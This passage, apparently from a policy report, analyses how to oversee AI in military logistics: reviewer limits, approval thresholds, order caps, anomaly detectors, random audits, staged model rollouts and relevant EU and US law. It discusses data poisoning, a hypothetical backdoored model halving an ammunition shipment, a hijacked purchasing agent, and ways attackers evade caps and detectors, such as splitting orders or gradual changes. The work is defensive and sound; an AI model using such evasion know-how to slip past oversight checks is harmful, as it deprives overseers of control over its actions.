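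According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The most effective designs encourage users to question the output and check it independently. For the pump, the screen could show the date of the last physical count and the name of someone at the warehouse who can confirm it. This would probably help more than a fluent explanation of why no order is needed.

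### What a useful review requires

A reviewer needs independent information, enough time, competence and the authority to refuse. Being strong in three of these may not make up for lacking the fourth.

The aircraft experiment shows why independent information matters. In the easier rounds, participants could compare the aircraft's wings and tail with a guide. In the harder rounds, one of the three identifying features was completely hidden, so even a careful person could not always tell whether the advice was correct. A planner who sees only the database's count of 400 pumps is in the same position. The planner needs a fact from outside the database to find the error, such as a photograph of the shelf or a phone call to the warehouse.

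Adding a second reviewer doesn't solve this problem. If two people each catch half of all false claims, and they work independently from different evidence, they will together miss about a quarter:

0.5 × 0.5 = 25%

If the second person reads only the first person's report, the two could still miss close to half. Something like this may have happened with the ship, where commanders seem to have relied on the analyst, and the analyst to have relied on the chatbot.

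Reviewers have little time because saving time is one of the main reasons for using AI. Kahn and colleagues report that, with an AI system and only 20 people, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the targeting performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had over 2,000 support staff. Those 20 people could hardly have examined the raw information as closely as the 2,000 did.

If 30 people reviewed all of DLA's roughly 10,000 automated orders a day, they would have less than a minute and a half for each order in an eight-hour shift. That is enough time to compare an order with the previous one, but not to call a warehouse and wait for someone to count the stock. If the team reviewed only 100 orders, it could spend more than two hours on each. But if the software chose the 100 most unusual orders, a plausible false order would rarely be among them.

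A competent reviewer knows the goods as well as the software. Someone who has bought hydraulic pumps before will probably notice that eight weeks is too short a lead time, while a data scientist who understands the model perfectly may not. The cadets' results suggest that people can learn to use advice more carefully, but even an expert on the part needs to know that the stock count could be false.

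A reviewer with authority can stop an order without proving that it is wrong. In the ship case, officials halted an operation that had already begun. A junior planner may have the same power on paper but little reason to use it. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to blame someone more for a harmful action than for harmful inaction, even if the result is the same. Accepting the software's recommendation can feel like doing nothing, while rejecting it is a visible decision. A planner may therefore expect more blame for rejecting a good order than for letting a bad one through.

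Refusing a recommendation also often takes more work than accepting it. At DLA, for example, removing an item from automated purchasing requires a written reason and senior approval. Such rules may prevent careless objections, but they discourage a planner who has only a suspicion.

### When an override makes things worse

An override is a human decision to change or reject the software's recommendation. It helps if the planner knows something that isn't in the software's data, such as the date of a large exercise that will use 60 extra pumps. It can do harm if the planner mistakes ordinary variation for an error, or adds a little to every order to be safe.

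Small additions to an order can grow as they pass up a supply chain. In the earlier supply chain of four firms, each firm's ordering rule increased an unexpected order by 40%. If a planner at the shop added 20 units to one order, the wholesaler would order 28 extra units, the distributor would order 39, and the factory would schedule 55.

Even a fairly good reviewer can make more wrong changes than right ones, because most recommendations are sound. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 recommended orders are false. The reviewer catches half of the false ones but also wrongly changes 5% of the good ones:

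false orders caught: 10 × 50% = 5

good orders spoiled: 990 × 5% ≈ 50

The review reduces losses only if a false order costs at least ten times as much as a wrong override, before counting the reviewer's salary. A false order for a critical pump might well cost that much, because one shortage can keep a vehicle out of service for months, but one for office paper almost certainly wouldn't. If only one order in 1,000 were false, a false order would have to cost about 100 times as much as a wrong override.

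A more skilled reviewer who caught 80% of the false orders and spoiled only 1% of the good ones would make eight correct changes and about ten wrong ones. The review would then be worthwhile even if a false order did only slightly more harm than a wrong change. Reducing wrong changes matters more here than catching the last few false orders.

These percentages are invented, and the aircraft experiments can't supply real ones for stock planning because they didn't involve ordering stock. An organisation can measure its own by recording the original recommendation, the planner's change and the eventual result. DLA's staff overruled some of the lead times from the agency's model. If the actual lead times were closer to the staff's figures than to the model's, the overrides helped. The agency would also need to check the recommendations its staff accepted to find out how many errors they had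 missed.

Fear of an attack could lead planners to override the AI when doing so is harmful. A planner who has just learned about a false demand record may reject the next surge in orders, even though a real operation is causing it. An adversary could then create a shortage without corrupting any more data, by making planners distrust data that is accurate.

### How manual skill fades

Planners learn what a reasonable order looks like by placing many orders and seeing the results. When software places the orders, they get less of this practice. Experienced staff may forget details such as which supplier is always late in winter, and new staff may never learn them.

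Suppose ten planners manage 2,000 parts, each reordered four times a year. Without automation, each planner makes 800 ordering decisions a year. If software handles 99% of them, each planner makes eight. Those eight are likely to be the most unusual cases, so they teach the planner little about normal orders. The planner may still be officially responsible for the other 792 while becoming worse at noticing errors in them.

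Defense One also published a warning that AI can discourage experienced analysts from using the intuition they need to identify rare exceptions. The same concern is plausible for planners, though the warning doesn't show how quickly a skill declines or how much practice would preserve it.

Military targeting is an example of a whole profession losing its skills. In The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's early AI work, says the targeting career field withered over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism. By 2017, he could barely find people to fill the jobs. AI is unlikely to have caused that decline, because the military was only beginning to use it for this work. But the decline suggests that an organisation can lose an important skill and not notice until it needs that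 skill again.

Shanahan's remarks followed a US missile strike on an Iranian school that killed more than 150 people. AI's role in the strike is disputed. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former officials and others familiar with the bombing campaign blame people. Shanahan said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence, but a command can do this only if it has people who know how.

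The same difficulty would arise if DLA had to switch off a corrupted model. Its planners would have to set lead times and reorder points themselves, possibly during a war and for thousands of parts at once. A planner who had made only eight such decisions in the previous year would be slow and would probably make many mistakes.

Regular practice could limit the decline. If planners made their own estimates for 5% of the 8,000 decisions each year before seeing the software's recommendation, each planner would make 40 a year. The estimates would take time, and many might be less accurate than the software's. But a large difference between a planner's estimate and the software's would give the planner a reason to check the stock count. Comparing the planners' accuracy from year to year would also show whether they could still do the job without the model.

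## Which decisions should need human approval, and what limits should bind the rest?

Planners can't check every order properly when there are thousands, so an organisation has to choose which ones a person reviews and limit what the software can do with the rest. Fixed limits are probably best for most orders, with human approval for those that are hard to undo or that use up something scarce. Monitoring also helps, but it is often too slow to be the only safeguard.

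### Approval, monitoring or fixed limits?

The case for approving every action is that a person may know something the software doesn't and can be held responsible for the result. Security agencies favour human approval for AI agents, though not for every action. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six agencies from five countries advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to require a person's approval before any high-impact action. In August, after an AI agent behaved in an unintended way, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again recommended that a person review and approve what agents do. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), a guide to AI in industrial machinery from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners, adds that human oversight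 keeps staff in practice for emergencies.

Spending five minutes reviewing each of DLA's roughly 10,000 automated orders would take 833 hours a day, or 104 people working eight-hour shifts.

Supporters of automated execution with monitoring want to avoid this delay. Logistics Viewpoints argues that connected agents coordinate faster, with fewer manual handoffs, and can adjust plans across a whole network in real time. People would watch for unusual decisions, handle cases where the software has low confidence, and override it when necessary. The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, a government standard, allows oversight by a person on the loop, but also calls for people to be able to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions.

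With this design, people may notice a problem too late. CISA warns that when AI directly controls equipment, problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. The six agencies describe a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finances, e-mail and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. Someone watching the logs might see nothing wrong, because a trusted agent carried out every action.

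Fixed limits depend less on someone noticing a problem. Engineers call such a limit a guardrail when something outside the model enforces it. DLA's purchasing system already makes some awards automatically if the product is the right one and the price is within set bounds, and sends others to a person, for example when a contractor objects to a term, according to Federal News Network. The Army's GCSS-Army database similarly holds supply requests for review if they are very expensive, ask for an excessive quantity, or involve sensitive or restricted items, according to *Army Sustainment Command's role in replacing the Standard Army Retail Supply System* (Williams, 2014).

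A guardrail works even when the model has been compromised and nobody is checking its decisions, but it stops only actions that exceed its limit. DLA's limit has been high. The Wisconsin Procurement Institute's *Acquisition Hour* (2019) gives a ceiling of $250,000 for the agency's automated purchases at the time. That is about 35 times the average automated award in Perry's later figures, so an attacker could have multiplied a typical order by 30 without reaching the ceiling.

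### When headquarters can't be reached

The military can also argue that approval may be too slow in a war, or impossible if communications fail. In *From Regulation to Reality*, Besaw (2026) argues that the Army's Cold War-era logistics rules no longer meet the demands of large-scale combat, and that policy should give commanders more freedom to act. That argument is about existing regulations, but a rule requiring headquarters to approve each AI recommendation could slow supply in the same way.

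Suppose a unit holds three days of fuel and jamming cuts its link to headquarters for five days. If headquarters has to approve every delivery, the unit will have no fuel for the last two days. Letting software at the depot send fuel without approval would prevent this. A small risk of a corrupted order seems acceptable when the alternative is a certain shortage.

However, the jamming also cuts the software off from new data, so it would be working from stock figures up to five days old. A rule that removes human approval whenever communications fail would also let an enemy who had already corrupted the fuel records avoid the check by jamming the link.

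Approval in advance avoids most of this. Before the fighting, a commander could authorise the depot to send the unit 5,000 gallons of fuel a day for up to five days without further contact. The unit would still be supplied, and false records could misdirect at most 25,000 gallons before the authorisation expired. An officer at the depot, rather than headquarters, could approve anything beyond that.

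An uncrewed supply boat that loses contact mid-voyage is a harder case because nobody is on board to make decisions. Before it left, its operators would have to approve the destination, the permitted area and the conditions for turning back.

Speed matters less for many logistics decisions than for combat. A pump takes 26 weeks to arrive, so an hour of human review adds almost nothing to the wait. The military argument for speed is therefore weak for most purchasing, though it is strong for deliveries that a unit needs today.

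### A rule for approval

Reviewing an order is worthwhile if the expected loss it prevents is greater than the cost of the review:

p × c × L > R

Here p is the probability that the order is false, c is the probability that the reviewer catches a false one, and L is the loss the organisation couldn't recover. R is the cost of the review, including any delay and any good orders the reviewer spoils.

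If one order in 1,000 is false, a reviewer catches half of the false ones, and each review costs $5 of staff time, then approval is worthwhile only when a false order would cause a loss of more than $10,000. If the review also causes a delay that costs $45, that threshold rises to $100,000. But if a detector has flagged the order and 4.5% of its alerts are real, a $5 review is worthwhile when the loss would exceed about $220.

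The size of an order, its reversibility and the scarcity of the part all affect the loss, L. A larger order can waste more money, money spent on an order that nobody can cancel is lost, and a shortage of a part with no substitute can cost far more than the part. Independent evidence affects c, the chance that a reviewer catches the error. Without such evidence, a reviewer would almost never catch a false stock count, so few losses would be large enough to justify the review.

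The formula is hard to use directly because nobody knows p, and attackers will concentrate on the orders where L is high. A simpler rule is to let software act alone if the action is small, easy to reverse and doesn't involve a scarce item. If the action fails one of those tests, the software may act only after a source outside the ordering database confirms the facts. If the action fails two or more, or nobody can confirm the facts, it should require approval from a person who has looked at evidence from outside the database.

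An order should count as small only if it is both cheap and small compared with normal use. The rule should also cover decisions to cut or cancel orders, because an adversary could use them to cause a shortage.

People should decide in advance which items and actions need human approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and having the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide when a person must approve. If scarcity is judged by the current stock count, an attacker could avoid the approval requirement by falsifying the count to make a scarce part look plentiful. Planners can prevent this by defining scarcity by lead time and the lack of a substitute instead.

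### Stationery, fuel, ammunition and an aircraft part

The table applies the rule to four invented cases.

| Action | Small? | Easy to reverse? | Scarce item? | Outside evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder office paper | Yes | Yes | No | Little | Software acts alone |
| Send a fuel convoy | No | Only before departure | Sometimes | Tank gauge, unit's own report | Person approves |
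| Move scarce ammunition | No | Slowly | Yes | Physical count, firing reports | Person approves |
| Order a part for a grounded aircraft | Yes | Usually | Yes | Mechanic with the broken part | Software acts after confirmation |

Suppose an office uses 20 boxes of paper a month and a false record makes the software order 60. The office has to store the extra boxes and can skip the next two monthly orders. Having a person approve every paper order would cost more than this mistake. The software should still buy only from existing suppliers, because an attacker might mainly want to control who gets paid.

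The officer in charge should approve a fuel convoy shortly before it leaves, when the information is newest and cancelling still does little harm. If the database shows 5,000 gallons at the destination but a soldier reads 20,000 on the tank gauge, the officer can hold the convoy. Once the trucks leave, the crews may be in danger and another unit may have lost its delivery. The convoy commander should still be able to reject a new route from the software after departure.

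Scarce ammunition fails all three tests. In Mohr's hypothetical attack, a backdoored model halves a shipment to the Pacific, and a check for excessive quantities would not flag it because the order is too small. The approving officer needs to see the usual allocation, the proposed one, and a count from the ammunition store. This review may take an hour or more, but an army moves its scarcest ammunition much less often than it orders paper. If communications might fail, the officer can approve a ration in advance.

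Human approval is most likely to do harm in the case of the aircraft part. If a transport flight leaves in two hours and approval takes twelve, the part misses that flight and the aircraft stays grounded until the next one. The order is for a single part, which can usually go back into stock if the aircraft didn't need it. A mechanic holding the broken part also has better evidence than a distant reviewer could find in the database. The software can order the part as soon as the mechanic confirms its number.

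Unless the urgency of a request is confirmed, attackers could label their own requests as urgent to avoid review. If the only available part is at another base, a person should decide whether to take it, because the part is scarce and taking it may ground another aircraft there, which makes the decision hard to reverse.

### How many alerts can people review?

A detector can choose which of the remaining orders need a closer look. Suppose 10 of DLA's 10,000 daily orders are manipulated, and a detector catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the others:

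real alerts: 10 × 95% = 9.5

false alerts: 9,990 × 2% ≈ 200

share of alerts that are real: 9.5 / 209 ≈ 4.5%

review time: 209 × 5 minutes ≈ 17 hours

Three people could review the flagged orders in a day. If they performed like the reviewer in the earlier example, who catches half of the manipulated orders and wrongly changes 5% of the good ones, they would stop about five manipulated orders and spoil ten good ones. Reviewing all 10,000 orders at the same rates would also stop about five, but it would spoil about 500 good orders and require more than 100 people. The detector is useful mainly because it reduces the number of good orders that people review.

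Still, more than 95% of the alerts are false, and after a few weeks reviewers may start dismissing them without much thought. CISA advises operators to compare a system's false positives with the base rate of true ones, and in its example of an AI maintenance system, false alarms must be rare enough to prevent operator fatigue.

Reviewers would also need more than five minutes to arrange a physical count. If each review took half an hour, 209 alerts would take 105 hours, which is a day's work for 13 people. A less sensitive detector might work better. If it caught 80% of the manipulated orders but wrongly flagged 0.5% of the others, it would raise about 58 alerts a day, which four people could divide among themselves and review for half an hour each. If the extra time let them recognise 90% of the real ones instead of half, they would stop about seven manipulated orders a day instead of five.

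These figures assume that the attacker hasn't adapted to the detector. If an attacker learned to evade it, and the detector caught only 30% of the manipulated orders, the number of alerts would fall only from 209 to 203. The staff's workload would barely change, so they would have no reason to suspect that the detector was failing. The agency could check for this by regularly adding a few test orders with known errors, cancelling them before they reached a supplier, and counting how many the detector flagged.

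The workload would also rise in a crisis. If unusual but genuine orders pushed the false-alert rate to 10%, reviewers would face about 1,009 alerts a day, or 84 hours of work. An attacker could cause the same overload by creating many odd-looking orders to hide one that matters. The agency therefore has to decide beforehand what happens to alerts that nobody has time to review.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that AI agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. This is sensible for a payment, but holding an order for food or medicine can be as harmful as sending a wrong one. A compromise is to send a week's supply immediately and hold the rest until someone has reviewed the order.

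The calculation also leaves out orders that the software should have placed but didn't. If DLA ran the same detector every day on the 165,000 items whose lead times it changed, the 2% false-alert rate alone would produce 3,300 false alerts and 275 hours of work a day. DLA would have time to run this check only on a short list of critical parts, perhaps once a week.

### Caps on size and change

A cap on order size stops a corrupted model from buying a ten-year supply of pumps in one order, but not from splitting the purchase into many small orders. Under a $25,000 cap, an attacker who can't place one $240,000 order may be able to place 20 orders of $12,000 each. Buyers inside an organisation also know they can split orders to get around a limit. Georgia Tech sends all purchase requests of $25,000 or more to its purchasing staff and prohibits splitting an order into smaller ones.

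Software can enforce the same prohibition by adding up orders over time. For the pump, the caps might be 60 in one order and 150 in any three months, across all suppliers and user accounts. The three-month cap would catch the split orders, but not an attacker who bought 140 pumps every three months instead of the 130 the Army needs.

A cap on the rate of change limits sudden jumps in a forecast, a lead time or a stock target. If the pump's forecast can't change by more than 10% a month without approval, nobody can halve it overnight. But a patient attacker could still cut it by 10% every month and reach almost the same result in half a year:

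1 − 0.9^6 ≈ 47%

A second limit, on the total change over a year, would stop this, though smaller changes would still get through. Both limits would slow the response to a real war. If demand for pumps tripled, a forecast that could rise by only 10% a month would need about a year to catch up, so a planner must be able to lift the limits quickly after checking that the surge is real.

Neither kind of cap prevents orders that are too small or never placed, so critical parts also need a minimum. The budget caps in the Beer Game had the same weakness. Suppose planners use past demand to work out when the next order for pumps is due, and a rule requires a physical count if that order is two weeks late. In the earlier example, a false count of 400 delayed the order by ten weeks and left the Army without pumps for 11. With this rule, the order would go out two weeks late and the shortage would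 last three weeks.

Attackers must not be able to change the limits. If the maximum order is three times average recorded demand, false demand records will raise the maximum along with the order. Planners should calculate the maximum from older records that they have checked, and store it where the ordering software can't change it. Changes to the limits need separate approval. The Defense Logistics Agency's *13.003 Policy* (2024) requires a designated official to approve any change to the system's ability to exclude items from automated buying, and each purchasing office to report its individual exclusions every month.

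### Second sources and random audits

Requiring a second source before an important order limits attacks that falsify a single record. For the pump, the software could be set not to act on a stock count until a warehouse clerk had counted the stock on the shelf and entered the number without seeing the database figure. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend checking the critical parts of an agent's output against several sources.

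They also suggest using redundant agents to check each other, which could catch a random mistake by one agent. But their agreement proves little if both read the same false count, or if a supplier provides both the invoice and the delivery receipt. Provenance checks may reveal that the data came from the same source.

Random audits make up for some of this because an attacker can't know which orders someone will examine. Suppose auditors choose 100 of the 10,000 daily orders at random and trace each one back to physical evidence. If 10 orders a day are manipulated, there will be 300 in a month, each with a 1% chance of selection. The chance that the auditors pick at least one is:

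1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

If auditors recognise only half of the manipulated orders they examine, they still have about a 78% chance of finding at least one. A random audit like this is therefore good at exposing a long campaign, but it would miss a single false order 99% of the time, even one for a critical part.

The Defense Logistics Agency's *1.602-2-90 Automated Procurement Systems Internal Controls (APSIC) Program* (2024) includes reviews of automated awards after they are made, oversight of the pricing logic and analysis of price trends. A price review should catch a supplier who charges too much, but it could easily miss 300 pumps bought at a fair price because of a false demand record, unless the reviewer also asked whether anyone needed them.

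### Model updates, stop controls and manual work

A corrupted model can change thousands of decisions on the day an organisation installs it. Engineers can reduce this risk by releasing the model in stages. They first run it beside the old one without letting it change any orders, then apply it to a few items, and expand its use only if the results look right. For DLA's 165,000 lead-time changes, a first stage of 1% would have covered 1,650 items. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend phased deployment and keeping earlier versions so staff can return to them.

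A staged trial works well against a faulty update or poisoning that makes the model worse in general. A backdoor will probably pass every stage if its trigger doesn't appear during the trial. A short trial also can't show whether a new lead time is correct. If the model cuts its estimated lead time for pumps from 26 weeks to eight, engineers can see the change at once, but they would have to wait at least eight weeks to check it against a delivery.

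A stop control lets a person halt automated orders immediately. If an attack corrupts 1% of 10,000 orders a day, stopping the system after an hour instead of a day cuts wrong orders from 100 to about four. Stopping the system can't bring back goods that have already left, and it makes matters worse if the attacker wants a shortage. An adversary might cause a visible error to frighten the agency into stopping everything. The control should therefore work separately for each supplier or group of items, and simple standing orders should replace whatever it stops.

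Those standing orders are part of manual operation, which protects against an attack that disables the AI or makes people stop trusting it. Ten planners who spend ten minutes on each decision can make 480 decisions in an eight-hour day, less than 5% of DLA's 10,000 orders. They need to know beforehand which 480 to handle first. The other orders would have to use fixed quantities based on past use until the software was back in use.

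Planners could test whether the plan works by switching off the software for one group of items for a day every few months and placing the orders themselves. CISA recommends that operators set performance and safety thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, and that their emergency plans include ways to bypass or replace the AI. It also suggests training staff to check AI output against other instruments or their own senses.

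Corrupted records can still mislead people planning by hand if they use the same records as the AI. An agency could reduce this risk by keeping an offline copy of the last physical count of its critical parts.

### Should a convoy take the worse road?

An adversary that can predict a route planner's output doesn't have to corrupt it. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method, finds the route with the lowest total distance, expense or risk. An enemy with the same information can run the same calculation and wait along that route. In *Contested Logistics*, an article in the Army's professional magazine for logisticians, Smith (2024) therefore argues for deliberately "irrational, non-optimal, and unpredictable actions."

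Smith, a mathematician who teaches at Army Sustainment University, doubts that machine learning alone will solve this, because very little data exists from wars in which an enemy attacked supply routes. He proposes choosing routes at random with set probabilities, such as 50% for route 1 and 25% each for routes 2 and 3.

He doesn't explain where these numbers come from, but a small example can produce them. Suppose the enemy can ambush only one route per trip. An ambush on route 1, which crosses open ground, destroys the convoy 40% of the time. On the other two routes it succeeds 80% of the time. If the convoy always takes route 1, the enemy will wait there and the chance of loss is 40%. With Smith's probabilities, it becomes:

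ambush on route 1: 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%

ambush on route 2 or 3: 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%

The enemy can't do better than 20% wherever it waits, even if it knows the probabilities.

Smith doesn't estimate how much the longer routes would slow deliveries. If route 1 takes four hours and the others take six, the average trip takes five hours, 25% longer than on route 1. The same trucks would deliver about 20% less fuel, ignoring loading time. If the enemy sets an ambush on 5% of trips, random routes would save about one convoy in every 100 trips and add 100 hours of driving. A supermarket with no enemy would gain nothing from this, but most armies would accept the extra driving unless they were already so short of trucks that a 20% cut in deliveries would leave units without fuel.

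In this example, an irrational enemy can't push the loss above 20% either, so game theory's assumption of rational players is less of a flaw here than Smith suggests. Bad estimates are more dangerous. If an ambush on route 1 really succeeds 80% of the time, an enemy who waits there will destroy the convoy on 40% of trips. An adversary who can falsify the reports behind the estimates could also make one route look so safe that the software chooses it almost every time. A fixed maximum, such as 60% of trips for any route, would limit this.

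Random routes also make tampering harder to notice. If half the trips use slower roads, a detour inserted by an intruder looks normal, and the convoy commander has less reason to call the depot about it. The officer who makes the random choice should therefore keep a separate record of it, so that the commander can compare it with the route on the screen before leaving.

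## What do law and official policy require?

Few binding rules deal directly with corrupted logistics models, so an organisation that wants human approvals and fixed limits on its logistics AI mostly has to adopt them voluntarily. The EU has some binding rules, but they cover a minority of logistics systems and don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. In the United States, contract law covers some defence suppliers and criminal law covers most break-ins. Most technical advice there is voluntary.

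### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

Most requirements in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 15*, such a system must withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change its outputs by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, its developer must have ways to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, corrupted pre-trained components, and inputs designed to cause a mistake.

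Article 15 also covers systems that keep learning while in use. Their developers must reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will distort later inputs. The pump example had a similar feedback loop, in which a shortage distorted the records used for retraining.

These duties are vague. The article requires an "appropriate" level of security and leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. Nolte's *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* identifies shortcomings in the provisions. The duty to resist manipulation concerns "unauthorised third parties", so it may not cover a supplier who enters a false delivery date through its own account, since the supplier has permission to enter delivery dates. A court might still apply the article's broader requirement that a system be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies.

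Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, so automated ordering could comply if a person monitors it and can intervene.

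Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (which might include enough time). But neither article requires the overseer to have evidence from outside the system, such as a physical stock count.

### Which logistics systems are high-risk?

Most logistics AI probably isn't high-risk under the EU AI Act. A system can be high-risk if it serves a sensitive purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, or if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that needs an independent safety assessment under other EU law.

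Annex III includes critical infrastructure, but RTR, the Austrian regulator, lists only digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, not warehouses, ports or the distribution of food and medicine. AI used in the listed infrastructure is high-risk only if it is a safety component. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* classifies a system that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk. Its examples of AI that isn't high-risk include software that analyses traffic flow without controlling it, some predictive maintenance, and forecasts of energy demand.

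One of the excluded systems forecasts imbalances in an electricity grid. The Commission acknowledges that a malfunction could mislead operators and traders and affect the grid's stability, but sees no direct link between the system and the harm. A corrupted logistics forecast usually causes harm indirectly too, through the people and software that rely on it.

The European Commission's classification advice could change. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The definition of a safety component has also changed since the draft appeared in May. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) excluded AI used only for non-safety aspects of tasks such as optimisation and automation, but a system still counts as a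 safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. This makes the grid example harder to defend, because a blackout can endanger people. A hospital's medicine orders still aren't covered, however dangerous a shortage would be, because they fall outside the listed infrastructure.

Some logistics software is high-risk because of its effect on workers. *High-risk AI systems*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists workers' management among the Annex III areas. Software that assigns deliveries according to each driver's past behaviour can be high-risk, while software that assigns them by truck location probably isn't. A delivery company might have to use driver-scoring software that meets Article 15's standard on poisoning, but be free to use a stock forecaster that doesn't.

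The EU's NIS2 directive requires many larger transport, courier and food companies to manage risks to their computer systems, including risks to the integrity of their data. But it is a general cybersecurity law and doesn't set standards for forecasting models.

Warehouse robots come under separate rules. The July amendment moved machinery out of the part of the AI Act where Articles 14 and 15 apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

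### Delayed dates and the military exclusion

The amendment postponed the main duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Articles 14 and 15 therefore don't yet bind anyone. A design on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its developer changes it significantly, so a company could buy another unit of a 2026 design in 2029 without the new duties applying. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

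A lighter duty already applies to ordinary logistics software. Organisations that develop or use AI must take steps to help their staff understand it, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. A short introductory course might be enough, even if it led some staff to trust AI more.

The EU AI Act covers companies that sell AI in the EU, wherever they are based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. But it excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a company supplies it. A fuel-allocation model that a European army uses only for military purposes is therefore exempt. If a freight company used the same model for civilian deliveries, the exclusion wouldn't cover that use, but Articles 14 and 15 would apply only if the model qualified as high-risk.

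### What binds the Pentagon?

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's best-known policy on autonomy, governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, not logistics software. Rosen and Anderson-Samways criticise it in *AI Decision Support Systems* for leaving out software that recommends targets or courses of action, because such software can shape a decision before a commander sees it. The 2023 version also excludes unarmed platforms, so an uncrewed supply boat would be exempt too.

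Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the weapons directive. The Pentagon would have to name a person accountable for each engagement in which AI generated targets or recommended lethal force, and operators would have to review every AI-generated target. The extended directive would still not cover a model that halves an ammunition shipment, because that model doesn't choose a target. For purchases, DLA's own regulations on automated buying are more relevant than the directive.

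Congress imposed broader security duties in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. The act requires the Pentagon to write a department-wide policy on AI security. Section 1512 lists threats the policy must address, including model tampering, prompt injection and supply-chain attacks. Section 1513 requires a security framework for AI that the Pentagon buys. Section 1533 sets up a team to develop a standard method for assessing models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend more funding for tests until that method is ready.

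None of these sections is limited to weapons, so they should apply to logistics models. But they mainly require the Pentagon to write rules, and how well they protect a spare-parts forecast will depend on those rules. A supplier generally has no new duty until the requirement appears in its contract.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 puts more emphasis on speed. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth calls for the department to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and argues that moving too slowly is riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI. The strategy is an instruction to officials and doesn't override the act, but 30 days leaves little time for security tests or a staged release.

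### Voluntary guidance on data and attacks

The security agencies' joint guidance of May 2025 is the most useful official advice on false data, but it creates no legal duty. It covers risks from data suppliers, deliberate changes to data, and gradual drift, as well as the signatures and provenance records discussed earlier. ExecutiveGov reports that the guidance treats data as critical at every stage of an AI system's life and recommends verifying provenance when an organisation collects the data. For DLA, this would mean checking a delivery date when it enters the procurement history, rather than when engineers retrain the lead-time model.

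The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends actions for agencies to take, so a vendor wouldn't break the law just by ignoring it. ExecutiveGov overstates the plan's legal force when it reports that the plan "mandates" secure and resilient AI for national security.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary taxonomy of attacks on AI systems in March 2025. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge, and by when they occur in the model's life cycle. For models that make predictions, it covers evasion, poisoning and attacks on privacy. For models that generate text, it also covers prompt injection and supply-chain attacks. It describes defences against each type of attack and the limits of those defences.

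The taxonomy could help a buyer write a precise contract. A clause requiring tests for poisoned training data and altered pre-trained models is easier to check than one requiring a model to be "secure". A false stock count fits the taxonomy less well, because the model may respond correctly to the count it is given. A buyer would need a separate clause about checking the stock records.

### Does US law fit an attack on a logistics model?

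Mohr argues that US law covers data theft and break-ins much better than the manipulation of a model. Defence contractors must provide "adequate security" on computers that handle sensitive government information. They must also report cyber incidents affecting that information or operationally critical work, though they can't report poisoning they haven't noticed. If a contractor doesn't meet these requirements, the government can sue it for breach of contract. But Mohr points out that it is unclear what adequate security means for machine learning, and that suing a contractor that was attacked doesn't punish the attacker.

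The contract rules have changed since Mohr wrote in 2024. In November 2025 the Pentagon began phasing its cybersecurity certification programme into contracts, starting mainly with contractors' self-assessments. The programme focuses on keeping sensitive information secret, so a contractor could pass its assessment and still train a model on false delivery dates.

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It prohibits certain kinds of unauthorised access to computers, and it prohibits knowingly transmitting information that damages a computer. The act defines damage as impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Mohr proposes adding impairment to a program's output. The table summarises how he thinks the act applies to four kinds of attack.

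| Attack | Covered in 2024? | Covered after Mohr's amendment? |
|---|---|---|
| Break into a computer and poison its training data | Yes | Yes |
| Publish false data that a developer later collects | Probably not | No |
| Give a finished model an input designed to fool it | Probably not | Yes |
| Copy a model by observing its outputs | No | No |

Mohr reasons that the third attack doesn't damage the model, because the model keeps working normally on every other input. For published false data and copied models, he recommends policy instead of criminal law. He says the military should avoid training on public data, require its contractors to do the same, and keep its models' outputs secret. Avoiding public data would be difficult for an agency that uses commercial chatbots, since their developers train them on large amounts of public text.

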